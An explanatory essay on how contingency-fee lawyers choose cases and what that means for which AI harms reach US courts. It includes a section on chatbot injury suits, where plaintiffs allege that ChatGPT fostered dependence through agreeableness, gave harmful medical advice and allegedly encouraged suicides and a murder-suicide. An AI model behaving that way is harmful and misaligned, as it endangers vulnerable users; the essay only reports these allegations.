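# Contingency-fee lawyers and the private enforcement of AI harms

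## How a contingency-fee lawyer decides which cases to take

A contingency fee is a lawyer's fee that the client owes only if the client recovers money, usually about a third of the recovery. It pays for nearly all personal injury lawsuits in the United States. The lawyers who represent people who sue, mostly on these terms, are known as the plaintiffs' bar. American law relies on them for much of its enforcement. A government agency may fine a company for selling a dangerous product, but injured customers can also sue, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to take care. Legal scholars call this private enforcement. It now extends to artificial intelligence. A person whom an AI system has injured, misdiagnosed or overcharged can seldom get far in court without a lawyer who expects to profit from the case. Which AI harms reach court therefore depends heavily on which cases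 these lawyers take.

### Who pays for a lawsuit

Most injury suits rest on a tort claim. A tort is a wrong, other than a broken contract, for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay compensation (damages). In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person (the plaintiff) has to prove that the other side (the defendant) failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that the injury has a cost a court can express in dollars. For some harms, including many caused by defective products, liability is strict, which means the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. The plaintiff still has to prove causation under either standard, and doing so is expensive.

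In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyer, win or lose, whereas in England the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. An American plaintiff who spends $60,000 to win $50,000 therefore loses money, and few injured people could pay the $60,000 anyway. Contingency fees developed in response to this problem. English law had long banned champerty, in which a stranger to a lawsuit pursues it for a share of the winnings, and several American states adopted the ban. Then, as Calandrillo, Deliganis and Brocato recount in *Contingency Fee Conflicts* (2023), industrial and transport accidents produced large numbers of victims who could not pay a lawyer, and by the late nineteenth century many state courts had accepted contingency fees. Maine did not allow them until 1965.

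About 96 percent of personal injury litigation runs on contingency fees, according to Engstrom and Holland-Stergar's *Competition and Contingency Fees* (2026). The figure goes back to a 1993 article, though a 2016 article they also cite gives a similar range. Besides doing the legal work, the lawyer in such a case advances the expenses of the suit, which can easily reach five or six figures. If the case fails, the lawyer earns no fee and generally isn't repaid for the expenses. Much of that money goes to expert witnesses, who charge several hundred dollars an hour by Calandrillo and colleagues' account, with hand surgeons averaging $1,400.

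A contingency-fee lawyer is an investor. In *Lawyers Seeking Clients, Clients Seeking Lawyers*, Krishnan and Kritzer (1999) describe a lawyer's cases as a portfolio of risky investments, drawing on a survey of 511 Wisconsin lawyers and three months of observation in law offices. They think a fee too small for the work involved is a bigger risk than losing outright. In *The Economics of Plaintiff-Side Personal Injury Practice*, Hyman, Black and Silver (2015) studied 124 injury firms and found that modest cases help cover the overhead, while an occasional blockbuster brings in the great bulk of the fees. One lawyer they quote had as many as 200 cases a year and earned two-thirds of his gross fees from perhaps a dozen of them.

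### The acceptance rule

Danzon (1983), in *Contingent fees for personal injury litigation*, reduced the decision to a single inequality. A lawyer who cares only about average returns accepts a case if the expected fee at least covers the value of the time it will take. Danzon's inequality has no term for expenses. Adding the expenses that the lawyer can expect to lose gives a more realistic rule:

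f × p × D ≥ w × H + (1 − p) × E

Here f is the lawyer's share of the recovery, p the chance of winning, and D the recovery if the client wins. H is the number of hours the case will take, and w is what the lawyer could earn in an hour of other work. E is the money the lawyer advances for expenses. It is multiplied by (1 − p) because a lawyer who wins is normally repaid from the recovery, and so loses the money only if the case fails.

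Dividing both sides by f × p gives the smallest recovery that makes the case worth taking:

D* = (w × H + (1 − p) × E) / (f × p)

The chance of winning enters twice. A weaker case brings a smaller expected fee and also puts more of the expenses at risk.

Three invented cases show how the rule works, each with a fee of one-third and an hour worth $200.

Suppose a driver runs a red light in front of witnesses and causes a crash. The lawyer estimates a 90% chance of winning and expects to spend 20 hours, worth $4,000, and $1,000 in expenses. The 10% chance of losing makes the expected loss on expenses $100. With a one-third fee and a 90% chance of winning, each dollar of possible recovery is worth 30 cents to the lawyer. The case is therefore worth taking only if the possible recovery is at least $4,100 divided by 0.3, or about $13,700.

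Suppose a hospital's AI software wrongly reads a scan as clear, and a tumor grows for another year. The lawyer has to obtain the software company's records, hire a radiologist and a software expert, and show that the program, and not the doctor or the disease, caused the injury. If the chance of winning is 0.4, the work takes 1,000 hours and the expenses come to $150,000, then the time is worth $200,000 and the expected loss on expenses is $90,000. At a one-third fee, the lawyer needs a recovery of about $2.2 million to break even. If the patient has a valid claim worth $300,000, the expected fee is $40,000 against expected costs of $290,000, so the lawyer refuses the case. The lawyer would refuse even if certain to win, because the $100,000 fee would be only half the value of the time.

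If a pricing algorithm overcharges a customer by $40, the claim is too small to support an individual lawsuit. Even if the lawyer were certain to win and had no expenses, a one-third fee would cover only four minutes of work at $200 an hour, and the whole $40 would cover twelve.

The overcharge and the diagnosis claim are both negative-value claims, meaning valid claims that cost more to pursue than they are expected to bring in. The diagnosis claim has an expected recovery of $120,000 against $350,000 in time and expenses. A lawyer following the rule would take a $15,000 crash claim and turn away a $300,000 medical injury claim. The decision depends on the recovery relative to cost and risk, both of which can change while the injury stays the same. If an earlier lawsuit has already revealed how the software fails, the next patient's lawyer might need only 200 hours and $20,000 and have a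 0.7 chance of winning. The minimum would then drop to about $197,000, and the $300,000 claim would be worth taking.

Surveys of lawyers fit the general picture. Garber, Greenberg and colleagues found in *Do Noneconomic Damages Caps and Attorney Fee Limits Reduce Access to Justice* (2009) that lawyers are more willing to take a malpractice case when the expected hourly fee is higher. Over three-quarters of the attorneys Shepherd surveyed for *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System* (2014) reject more than 90 percent of the malpractice cases they screen.

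Contingency fees vary much less with the difficulty of a case than they do in Danzon's model. In the model, lawyers charge more for harder cases and turn one down only when the share needed to cover their time exceeds the whole recovery. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar find that actual fees stay at around 33 percent across different periods, types of case and qualities of lawyer, and that only 4.4 percent of the 500 injury lawyers' websites they examined gave any information about the fee. Since lawyers do not compete on price, they compete for the most profitable clients, and some people with valid but risky and laborious claims are left without a lawyer.

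In the crash case, a client who could pay by the hour and did not mind the risk would sue over anything above about $5,600. A contingency-fee lawyer needs a claim of $13,700, because the lawyer bears the full cost of the time and receives only a third of the proceeds. That client would therefore sue over a $10,000 claim, but a lawyer would turn it down at a one-third fee and take it only at 46 percent or more. Some lawyers do charge more than a third, and 40 percent is common in malpractice work, but this does little for very expensive cases. At 40 percent, the AI diagnosis case still needs a recovery of $1.8 million.

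The rule also assumes that a lawyer is indifferent to risk, which is more plausible for a large firm with hundreds of cases than for a small one with $150,000 tied up in a single lawsuit. It ignores the years a lawyer may wait for the money, and it treats the hours as fixed, though they depend a good deal on whether the case settles. Calandrillo and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 claim with a 60 percent chance of winning at trial and trial costs of $15,000, all of which the lawyer bears. Trial is worth $5,000 on average to the lawyer, who therefore does better with any settlement above $15,000. The client, who keeps two-thirds either way, should hold out for $60,000.

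Researchers disagree about how often lawyers act on that temptation. Krishnan and Kritzer found that most contingency-fee clients come through referrals and personal contacts, so a lawyer who serves clients poorly risks losing future business. Calandrillo and colleagues counter that most clients hire an injury lawyer only once and cannot judge the work. The effect on which cases lawyers take is fairly clear, though. The hope of an early settlement lowers H and E, so lawyers accept claims that could never cover the cost of a trial. A defendant known for fighting every claim can raise the minimum again.

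### Harms spread over many people

A concentrated harm is a large loss that falls on one identifiable person, such as a death. It gives the lawyer a large D and a client to represent, so whether the case is worth taking depends on the cost and difficulty of proof. Diffuse harm is spread over many people, each of whom loses little or cannot show an individual loss. It covers three different situations, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

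**Small traceable losses.** The $40 overcharge is an example. Each customer can show from a receipt who took the money and how much. If a million customers lose $40 apiece, the company gains $40 million, but no customer has a financial reason to sue alone. The only obstacle is that each claim is too small, and combining the claims can overcome it, most obviously through a class action, one lawsuit that decides the similar claims of many people.

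**Harms provable only statistically.** Suppose an algorithm for ranking social media posts raises the rate of eating disorders among its teenage users from 10 in a thousand to 12. Two of every twelve patients are ill because of the algorithm, but nobody can tell which two. Each of the twelve may have suffered badly, so D can be large. But a plaintiff in a civil case ordinarily has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, and here the probability is one in six. Without further evidence about a particular patient, all twelve would lose, including the two whom the algorithm made ill, so p is low however large D is.

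**Public harms with no individual claimant.** If AI-generated fakes wear down voters' trust in election results, the damage may be serious, yet no voter has a loss that a court could price. There is no D to take a share of, even across a million voters. A related problem arises when there is a client, but the client mainly wants the company to change its product. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar, setting out the criticisms of contingency fees, observe that "a lawyer cannot take one-third of a structural change," so the fee steers lawsuits toward money.

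### Too few lawsuits, or too many

A refused claim is a loss to the person who holds it, and Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has written a series of papers on whether it is also a loss to society. *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* (Shavell 1982) set out the basic model in the *Journal of Legal Studies*. *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (Shavell 1997), in the same journal, extended the reasoning to settlement and to spending at trial. A more formal treatment followed in the *International Review of Law and Economics*. The most readable treatment is *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell 2003), a working paper made up of chapters from a textbook.

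Someone deciding whether to sue weighs the likely award against their own costs. They ignore the defendant's legal costs and the public cost of the courts, which pushes toward too many lawsuits. They also ignore the deterrent benefit of suing, which is that other people take more care when they expect injured people to sue. Ignoring this benefit can push toward too few lawsuits, and nothing ensures that the two effects cancel out.

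In Shavell's example of too little suing, an accident costs the victim $1,000, and the injurer could cut its probability from 10 percent to 1 percent by spending $10. Suing would cost the victim $3,000, and defending would cost the injurer $2,000. Victims won't spend $3,000 to recover $1,000, so injurers don't expect to be sued and don't spend the $10. The expected cost to society is 10 percent of $1,000, or $100. If victims did sue, injurers would take the precaution, and the expected cost would be $10 plus 1 percent of $6,000 (the harm and both sides' legal costs), or $70. Lawsuits would therefore lower the expected cost to society, even though each one costs five times as much as the harm.

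In the opposite case, the harm is $10,000, the legal costs are the same, and the injurer can do nothing to prevent the accident. Every victim sues, because the $10,000 harm exceeds the $3,000 cost of suing. Each suit uses up $5,000 in legal costs without preventing any accidents.

The two examples differ in how cheaply the injurer can prevent the harm. In *The Level of Litigation*, Shavell (1999) gives numerical examples in which suing costs the victim $5,000, defending costs $8,000 and the courts spend $3,000. Victims will sue over any harm above $5,000. When precautions do little to reduce accidents, society is better off if victims sue only over harms above $22,888. When precautions are very effective, that threshold falls to $1,151. In principle, the state could correct the mismatch by charging a $17,888 filing fee in the first situation and paying a $3,849 subsidy in the second. The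 numbers assume strict liability and no settlements. Shavell thinks excessive suing is probably less of a problem under a negligence rule, where a careful defendant should win.

The plaintiff in the model considers the whole award, while a contingency-fee lawyer considers only a third of it, so the fee tends to reduce the number of suits, though not necessarily to too few. Danzon also noted that plaintiffs ignore some of the costs and benefits of suing, and concluded that contingency fees impose excessive costs on society only if the ignored costs exceed the ignored benefits.

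None of this work is about AI, but it suggests where lawsuits over AI harms might add deterrence. The pricing algorithm resembles the example of too little suing if the company could have caught the error with an inexpensive check. Shavell doubts that product lawsuits generally add much deterrence, since companies already fear losing customers, but he concedes that this depends on customers learning about the risks. Customers who can't see how an algorithm set a price often won't know they were overcharged and will keep buying. The company then has less reason to fear losing them, so the threat of a lawsuit would add more deterrence.

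## What research has found about the claims lawyers accept and refuse

Customers who never learn that an algorithm overcharged them will not call a lawyer. Most people with visible injuries don't call one either, so lawyers never get the chance to accept or refuse a large share of possible claims.

### Injured people who never claim

In the late 1980s the RAND Institute for Civil Justice surveyed Americans about accidental injuries from the previous year. Hensler, Marquis and colleagues (1991), in *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States*, reported that only 19 percent of the injured considered pursuing a liability claim and about 10 percent made one. Galanter (1996), in *Real World Torts*, reports that people in the survey claimed for 44 percent of motor vehicle injuries, 7 percent of work injuries and 3 percent of all others. Motor accidents accounted for almost two-thirds of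 the claims.

*RAND Survey of Compensation for Accidental Injuries in the United States* (Hensler, 2012), which describes the archived data, says the survey excluded fatal injuries, injuries that put people in institutions, injuries from pharmaceutical products and work-related stress. Deaths are among the claims that lawyers paid by percentage have most reason to want, so the 10 percent figure may understate how often the worst harms lead to a claim.

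A later RAND team surveyed more than 17,000 adults and followed up with about 3,000 who had suffered a significant injury or illness in 2017. Ellen Bublick summarized the results in a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. About 26 percent blamed someone else, 7 percent sought compensation from that party, and 2 percent sued. The drop from 10 percent to 7 doesn't show that Americans have become less likely to claim, because the team counted illnesses as well as accidents. Severity made a large difference, and 93 percent of people who blamed someone else for an extremely serious injury or illness sought compensation.

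Lawyers turned away 53 percent of the people who approached them, more than twice the rate in the 1980s survey, usually because a suit would cost too much or was unlikely to recover enough. That percentage comes from a small group, since only around 200 of the 3,000 sought compensation and not all of those went to a lawyer. Some of the people refused later found another lawyer. Bublick argues that the low rate of lawsuits does not prove that the system barely matters, because 2 percent of tens of millions of serious harms is still a great many cases.

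Galanter describes the process as a pyramid, which narrows because some people never notice that they have been hurt, others blame themselves or bad luck, and others decide that complaining isn't worth the trouble. Harvard researchers, whose New York study Galanter cites, estimated that medical negligence injured eight times as many patients as filed malpractice claims, and sixteen times as many as received any compensation.

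### The minimum claim in malpractice

Researchers have asked lawyers most directly about the cases they refuse in the field of medical malpractice. In May 2012, Shepherd emailed a survey to 23,026 addresses. Of the 464 lawyers who completed it, 259 mainly represented patients. She asked whether they had a minimum amount of potential damages below which they would refuse a case, and repeated the question for three different chances of winning.

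| Chance of winning | Median minimum damages | Minimum multiplied by chance of winning | Lawyers requiring $500,000 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | $250,000 | $237,500 | 28% |
| 51% | $500,000 | $255,000 | 71% |
| 25% | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | 83% |

Over half of the lawyers would refuse a case they were almost certain to win if it was worth less than $250,000. If the chance of winning was 51 percent, 13 percent of the lawyers would refuse the case whatever the damages, and 19 percent would if the chance was 25 percent.

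Multiplying each median by the chance of winning gives about $250,000 each time. With a one-third fee, the lawyer would earn a little over $80,000 on average. The typical respondent seems to raise the minimum in proportion to the risk, much as the acceptance rule predicts. The rule implies a somewhat higher minimum in weaker cases, because the lawyer is also more likely to lose the money advanced for expenses. But these medians come from round numbers that lawyers gave in a survey, so they can't support a finer comparison.

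The expenses are large enough to explain a high minimum. Shepherd's respondents put the average at about $18,000 for a case that ended without payment, $58,000 for one that settled and $97,000 for one they won before a jury. She concluded that 95 percent of malpractice victims would have great difficulty finding a lawyer unless their losses were well above the typical amount for their type of injury. That figure is an estimate based on comparing the lawyers' minimums with an insurance industry database of claims, not a count of people lawyers refused.

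Shepherd's survey has no meaningful response rate because nobody knows how many malpractice lawyers received the email. She acknowledges that lawyers worried about the state of their practice may have been more likely to answer. Jackson Healthcare, a private company, provided the survey software and some of the contact lists, though Shepherd states that the conclusions are her own. The sample was, however, similar to other samples of malpractice lawyers in experience and firm size.

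About half of the lawyers gave money as their main reason for refusing cases, with 39 percent naming insufficient damages and 12 percent naming complexity and expense. Nearly all the rest named unclear evidence of malpractice or unclear causation. Some of the patients they refused had a valid claim that would have been hard to prove, but others had no valid claim, so a lawyer who rejects 95 percent of callers may be rejecting a smaller share of malpractice victims.

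Another survey supports the minimum. Shepherd compares her result with Greenberg and Garber's 2009 RAND paper, *Patterns of Specialization in Medical Malpractice Among Contingency Fee Attorneys*, in which 53 percent of lawyers said they would automatically reject a case with expected damages under $250,000. The lawyers chose from a list of amounts, and the question did not specify a chance of winning.

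### Why small accident claims still find lawyers

In New York City, contingency-fee lawyers regularly take claims worth a twentieth of that minimum. Since 1957, courts there have required these lawyers to file a statement when a case closes, even if the client abandoned it or received nothing. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) analyzes, with permission, 292,689 of these confidential statements from Manhattan and the Bronx from 2004 to 2013.

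The median settlement was $12,000, and a quarter of settlements were below $4,800. A few very large settlements raised the average to about $89,000. About 84 percent of the cases settled, clients abandoned 13 percent, and a judge or jury decided just over 1 percent. Almost half of the cases ended before anyone filed a lawsuit.

Claims were more common in poor neighborhoods, with more per person in Harlem and the Bronx than on the Upper East and Upper West Sides. Helland and colleagues suggest that poorer people may suffer more injuries, perhaps because their homes and jobs are less safe, or that a few thousand dollars may matter more to them. The statements can't show which explanation is right, because they count claims, not injuries. They also leave out people whom lawyers refused, since they cover only cases a lawyer agreed to take. Still, these claim rates are hard to reconcile with the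 idea that contingency fees serve only the well-off, and the later RAND survey found no correlation between income and contacting or hiring a lawyer.

The cost of proof explains most of the difference between New York's small claims and the malpractice minimum. Helland and colleagues checked the original forms for a random sample of 100 New York cases and found that median expenses were 3 percent of the recovery. Lawyers hired experts in only 21 percent of the cases and, when they did, spent an average of $3,654 on them. The sample is small, and the forms give no expenses for cases that recovered nothing, but the contrast with malpractice is too large for either problem to explain.

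Suppose a New York claim settles for the median $12,000, with expenses of 3 percent, or $360. The lawyer's one-third share of the remainder is $3,880, which pays for about 19 hours at $200 an hour. That may be enough for a crash with a police report and an insurer willing to settle. If the same claim required $58,000 in expenses, the amount lawyers in Shepherd's study reported for an average malpractice settlement, the expenses would be almost five times the settlement.

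In the malpractice cases lawyers accept, expenses can be a small share of the settlement because the lawyers have already turned away the smaller claims. Shepherd's respondents reported an average settlement of about $652,000, so expenses of $58,000 were 9 percent of it.

An injury claim involving AI could resemble either an ordinary car crash claim or a malpractice claim. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian and the company's insurer accepts responsibility, the claim may be as cheap to settle as one from an ordinary crash. If the company denies fault and the lawyer has to show what was wrong with the software, the claim becomes more like a malpractice case, and a pedestrian with a broken wrist may not find a lawyer.

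These researchers studied claims by individuals, nearly all of them for personal injuries. None measured what happens to diffuse harms, so the conclusion that those fare worse is an inference from their results. The inference is strong for small traceable losses, because nine out of ten New York settlements were above $1,500, far more than a $40 overcharge. It is weaker for harms that can be proved only statistically, where a victim's loss may be well above the malpractice minimum but the cause is hard to prove. The malpractice surveys suggest that lawyers will refuse many such claims, but nobody has asked lawyers about them directly.

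### When the law limits fees or damages

If lawyers choose cases by expected profit, reducing the profit should make them refuse more cases. Several states have in effect tested this by limiting lawyers' fees and damages in malpractice cases.

Danzon estimated the effect of fee limits from her theoretical model. A lawyer with a smaller share of the recovery has less reason to spend time on a case, and less work means a lower chance of winning and a smaller award. The size of the effect depends on how much the extra work is worth. In her model, competition pushes the lawyer's share to the point where it equals the percentage increase in expected recovery from 1 percent more work. With a one-third fee, 1 percent more work therefore raises the expected recovery by a third of a percent. Once the lawyer has adjusted the hours to a lower fee, each 1 percent cut in the share reduces the expected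 recovery by

(1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1/2 percent.

Halving the fee from one-third to one-sixth would then reduce the expected recovery by about 25 percent. On a claim that would otherwise bring in $100 on average, the client would keep five-sixths of $75, or $62.50, instead of two-thirds of $100, or about $67. The client would therefore lose a little even if the lawyer still took the case. Danzon also predicted that lawyers would file fewer claims, but didn't estimate how many, and a client whose lawyer drops the case gets nothing.

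She and a colleague, Lee Lillard, also estimated the effect of ceilings on lawyers' fees in malpractice cases by 1976, comparing actual results with their statistical model's predictions without the ceilings. With the ceilings, the average settlement was 9 percent lower. The share of cases dropped without payment was 48 percent instead of 43 percent, and the share that went to a verdict was 4.6 percent instead of 6.1 percent.

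A 1975 California law limited both damages and lawyers' fees in medical malpractice cases. Plaintiffs could recover no more than $250,000 for noneconomic losses, such as pain or disfigurement, while economic losses, such as medical bills and wages, had no limit. Lawyers' fees were capped on a sliding scale, from 40 percent of the first $50,000 down to 15 percent of anything over $600,000. RAND (2004) examined 257 verdicts for patients from 1995 to 1999 and estimated that the law reduced what defendants paid by 30 percent, lawyers' fees by 60 percent and patients' net recoveries by 15 percent.

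A hypothetical $100 payment shows how these percentages fit together. With no limits and a one-third fee, the lawyer would receive about $33 and the patient $67. Under the law, the defendant would pay $70, with $13 going to the lawyer and $57 to the patient. Lawyers thus bore about two-thirds of the reduction.

The patients who lost the largest share of their awards had very serious injuries but economic losses of roughly $100,000 or less. On a hypothetical verdict of $100,000 for economic losses and $1 million for pain and suffering, a one-third fee would have been about $367,000. California's limits cut the recovery to $350,000 and the fee to $99,000. That fee was about as much as Shepherd's respondents spent on expenses in the cases they won before juries. California patients lost nearly eight of every ten malpractice trials, so a lawyer who expected such a case to go to trial had little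 reason to accept it.

The RAND researchers thought the limits would have changed which cases lawyers took, but they could not measure this from verdicts because patients whom every lawyer refused don't appear in trial records. Garber and colleagues described hypothetical malpractice cases, all with merit, to 965 plaintiffs' lawyers, asked how likely they were to accept them, and concluded that damages caps and fee limits both make it harder to find a lawyer in various circumstances. Using hypothetical cases keeps the quality of the claim fixed, which isn't possible with real case files, but lawyers answering a survey aren't risking any money.

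According to Shepherd, Stephen Daniels and Joanne Martin surveyed Texas lawyers in 2000 and again in 2006, after the state had capped noneconomic malpractice damages at $250,000. Sixty lawyers answered both times about the same three hypothetical patients, all with disfigured faces. By 2006 the lawyers were less willing to take each of the three cases, and the drop was greater for the patients with low economic losses. Children and retired people often have low economic losses because they have little or no income to lose.

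### Whether lawyers compete on price

Whether a fee limit leaves people without lawyers depends partly on how much profit lawyers make from the usual fee. If they earn more than they need to take a case, a limit can leave clients with more money without causing many refusals. If competition has already removed the excess, a limit will make some cases unprofitable. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar therefore treat competition as the central question. They argue that fee caps are a mistake in a competitive market, but that some intervention probably makes sense where competition has failed.

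Danzon noted that contingency percentages stayed remarkably stable between 1950 and 1980, while the number of American lawyers per person rose by about 70 percent. In her view, lawyers still compete, but over what the client will take home, so a lawyer who charges 33 percent and recovers more money can beat one who charges 25 percent. She compared them to real estate agents, who suggest a selling price as well as a commission.

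The comparison also shows the weak point in Danzon's argument. A home seller can check the final price against the agent's suggestion and against similar homes, but an injured client has few ways of knowing whether another lawyer would have recovered more. Danzon relied on referrals to discipline lawyers who promise too much, but acknowledged that no systematic evidence showed how common they were. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar also liken the market to brokerage, and their evidence that fees are uniform and seldom advertised suggests weak price competition.

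New York's records give them some support. In 1955 a retired judge, Isidor Wasservogel, reported that 60 percent of the fee agreements filed with the courts gave the lawyer half of the recovery. Two years later a court rule limited the fee to one-third or a similar sliding scale. In Helland and colleagues' sample from half a century later, most lawyers charged exactly one-third, and only three of the 100 cases had a fee below 30 percent. If lawyers had been competing on price, one would expect more fees below the legal maximum.

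That is fairly good evidence against price competition, but it doesn't show that lawyers make excessive profits on every case. A one-third fee may be generous for a crash claim that settles after a few phone calls and too low for a malpractice claim that needs several experts. The increase in dropped cases under the 1970s ceilings suggests that at least some malpractice claims were barely profitable without them. A lower fee limit on quick, clear accident claims would probably leave most of those clients with a lawyer, but the same limit on claims that are expensive to prove would lead lawyers to refuse more of them.

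## Which AI harms have reached the courts

Lawyers have filed dozens of claims against chatbot companies since 2024, even though these claims are expensive to prove. Most of the early ones concern a death, which can make the possible recovery large enough to justify the expense.

### The chatbot injury suits

Megan Garcia filed the first of these lawsuits in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets users talk with chatbots that play characters, along with the company's two founders and Google. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, thinks the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, in which case most injury claims will probably fail. Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead, saying at that early stage that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is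 speech." The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she also treated the chatbot as a product, which allowed Garcia to argue for strict liability.

Conway also kept Google and the founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the suit, stressed what this could mean for founders of other companies. Keeping Google in probably mattered more to a lawyer paid from the recovery, since a young company may be unable to pay a large judgment.

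In January 2026 news broke that the defendants were likely to settle Garcia's case and several others. A settlement ends a family's claim without a final ruling on free speech or on what counts as a product, so lawyers in later cases could still lose on either issue.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits followed on one day in November. In February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought twelve cases together as proceeding No. 5431, and by December 1 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One judge, now Ethan Schulman, manages the cases together, but unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and has to prove a separate injury.

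The plaintiffs mostly allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. They argue that ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner and readiness to agree made users dependent on it, and that OpenAI released it without adequate testing or warnings. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside product liability law. It also disputes that ChatGPT caused the harm. In the Raine case, as Calvert recounts, the company points to the boy's existing problems and says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis hotlines, trusted people and similar help more than 100 times.

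Five of the first eight cases concern deaths. In the other three, the plaintiffs survived and allege that ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder. Two of the suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October also involve survivors, who say they suffered psychosis and are now recovering. Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's medical advice. A woman with epilepsy died after the chatbot allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says he delayed treatment on the chatbot's advice until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

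Some suits are in federal court instead. Michigan Public (2026) reported seven suits by families of people killed or injured in a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. They allege that OpenAI knew of the shooter's violent conversations and failed to report them. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI had sought dismissal on the ground that the family already had a case in state court. The ruling therefore gives little indication of whether ChatGPT was to blame.

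### Who brings these suits, and why

Two law firms appear repeatedly in these cases. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which began in 2021 with claims against social media companies, worked with Tech Justice Law on Garcia's case and the seven November suits. Edelson represents the Raines and says it represents dozens of families in AI death and injury cases. It offers free consultations, and firms of this kind usually work on contingency.

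A lawyer applying the acceptance rule might well refuse a case about a single chatbot death. In the petition that San Francisco Superior Court granted, the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing eight cases for trial would require depositions (sworn interviews before trial) of at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, as well as terabytes of documents. Much of that work concerns how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o, one version of ChatGPT, so it can be used in every case.

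Lawyers can take smaller claims when they share work across cases. In a hypothetical litigation, the common work takes 10,000 hours and each plaintiff's own injury takes another 1,000, at $200 an hour. Each case has an even chance of winning and a one-third fee, and there are no expenses. A lawyer with one case has to cover $2.2 million of time, which requires a possible recovery of $13.2 million. If 33 cases split the common work evenly, each has to cover about $261,000, which requires a possible recovery of about $1.6 million. A family that has lost a child may have a claim that large, but lawyers would still refuse the smaller claim of someone who had a bad week after following a chatbot's advice.

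A firm that already has the earliest case has less to gain than other firms from pooling its work. OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, but two of Edelson's clients, the Raines and First County Bank, the executor for Soelberg's mother, opposed it. The coordination order paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over.

Fees are not the only motive for bringing these cases. Tech Justice Law investigated the Raine case in the summer of 2025, brought in Edelson, helped write the complaint and later left the case. When an advocacy organization does some of the early investigation, the law firm has less work to pay for. Such an organization may also want results that produce no fee. According to Tech Justice Law, the father of Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old who killed himself, is seeking a court order against OpenAI as well as money. Such an order might require the company to change its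 product.

An early case can be worth more than its fee, even to a firm that cares only about money. Edelson advertises its "first" AI cases to potential clients and represents state attorneys general in investigations of technology companies. Calvert notes that many firms are now setting up practices in AI suicide cases. So the chatbot suits show that lawyers will take cases involving very serious injuries with a disputed cause, but they can't show whether the fee alone would be enough.

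### What federal opinions cover

Lawsuits over deaths attract far more press than most AI litigation, so news coverage is a poor guide to AI litigation as a whole. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, instead searched the US government's online archive for federal court opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. They removed those in which AI was not central to the dispute, which left 559 opinions from 2006 to April 2026. They developed a set of topics by hand and had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, sort most of the opinions into them. When they checked 50 of its answers, agreement was high.

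| Topic | Opinions | Share of all 559 | Share of the 342 not about AI use in court |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI used in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | – |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| Discrimination and bias | 22 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Anti-competitive conduct | 18 | 3.2% | 5.3% |

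The 217 opinions in the top row mostly concern people who submitted AI-generated documents to a court. The last column excludes them because they provide little evidence about the harms AI does elsewhere.

The topics are broader than their names suggest. Consumer protection includes claims by investors that a company exaggerated its AI, and harmful conduct includes a company's claim that another used its AI service without paying. The number of opinions about someone an AI system physically injured is therefore probably well below 38.

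Individuals were the plaintiffs in 150 of the 342 opinions, and companies in 138. About 81 of the company opinions involved intellectual property. Much of the intellectual property category, the largest, therefore has nothing to do with contingency fees, because a company protecting a patent can usually pay its lawyers by the hour. Of the 150 opinions with individual plaintiffs, 37 involved class actions. Among these, 25 relied on consumer protection law, 16 on privacy law and 9 on tort law, with some relying on more than one.

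Yu and Hutson then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm. Their percentages imply 988 incidents as of March 2026. Discrimination and systems that work worse for some groups than for others made up 147 of these, or 14.88 percent, compared with 4.69 percent of the opinions.

That second figure is a share of 469 opinions, although the full count is 559. The smaller total seems to be a mistake that comes from counting 127 opinions on AI in legal proceedings instead of the 217 given in the text. The discrepancy doesn't change the finding, because discrimination accounts for 3.9 percent of all 559 opinions and 6.4 percent of the 342 that remain when those on legal proceedings are excluded, both less than half its share of incidents.

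Other kinds of incident had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale accounted for 84 incidents (8.50 percent), and safety failures and limitations of AI systems for 261 (26.42 percent). By contrast, there were 135 opinions on intellectual property but only two incidents in the nearest category.

Some of this arises because the incident database sorts events by what went wrong with the technology, whereas courts sort them by legal claim. An injury caused by a system's failure may be a safety failure in the database and a negligence claim in court. Yu and Hutson acknowledge this problem, and only one researcher matched the two sets of categories. The comparison for discrimination is more reliable because the word means roughly the same thing in both.

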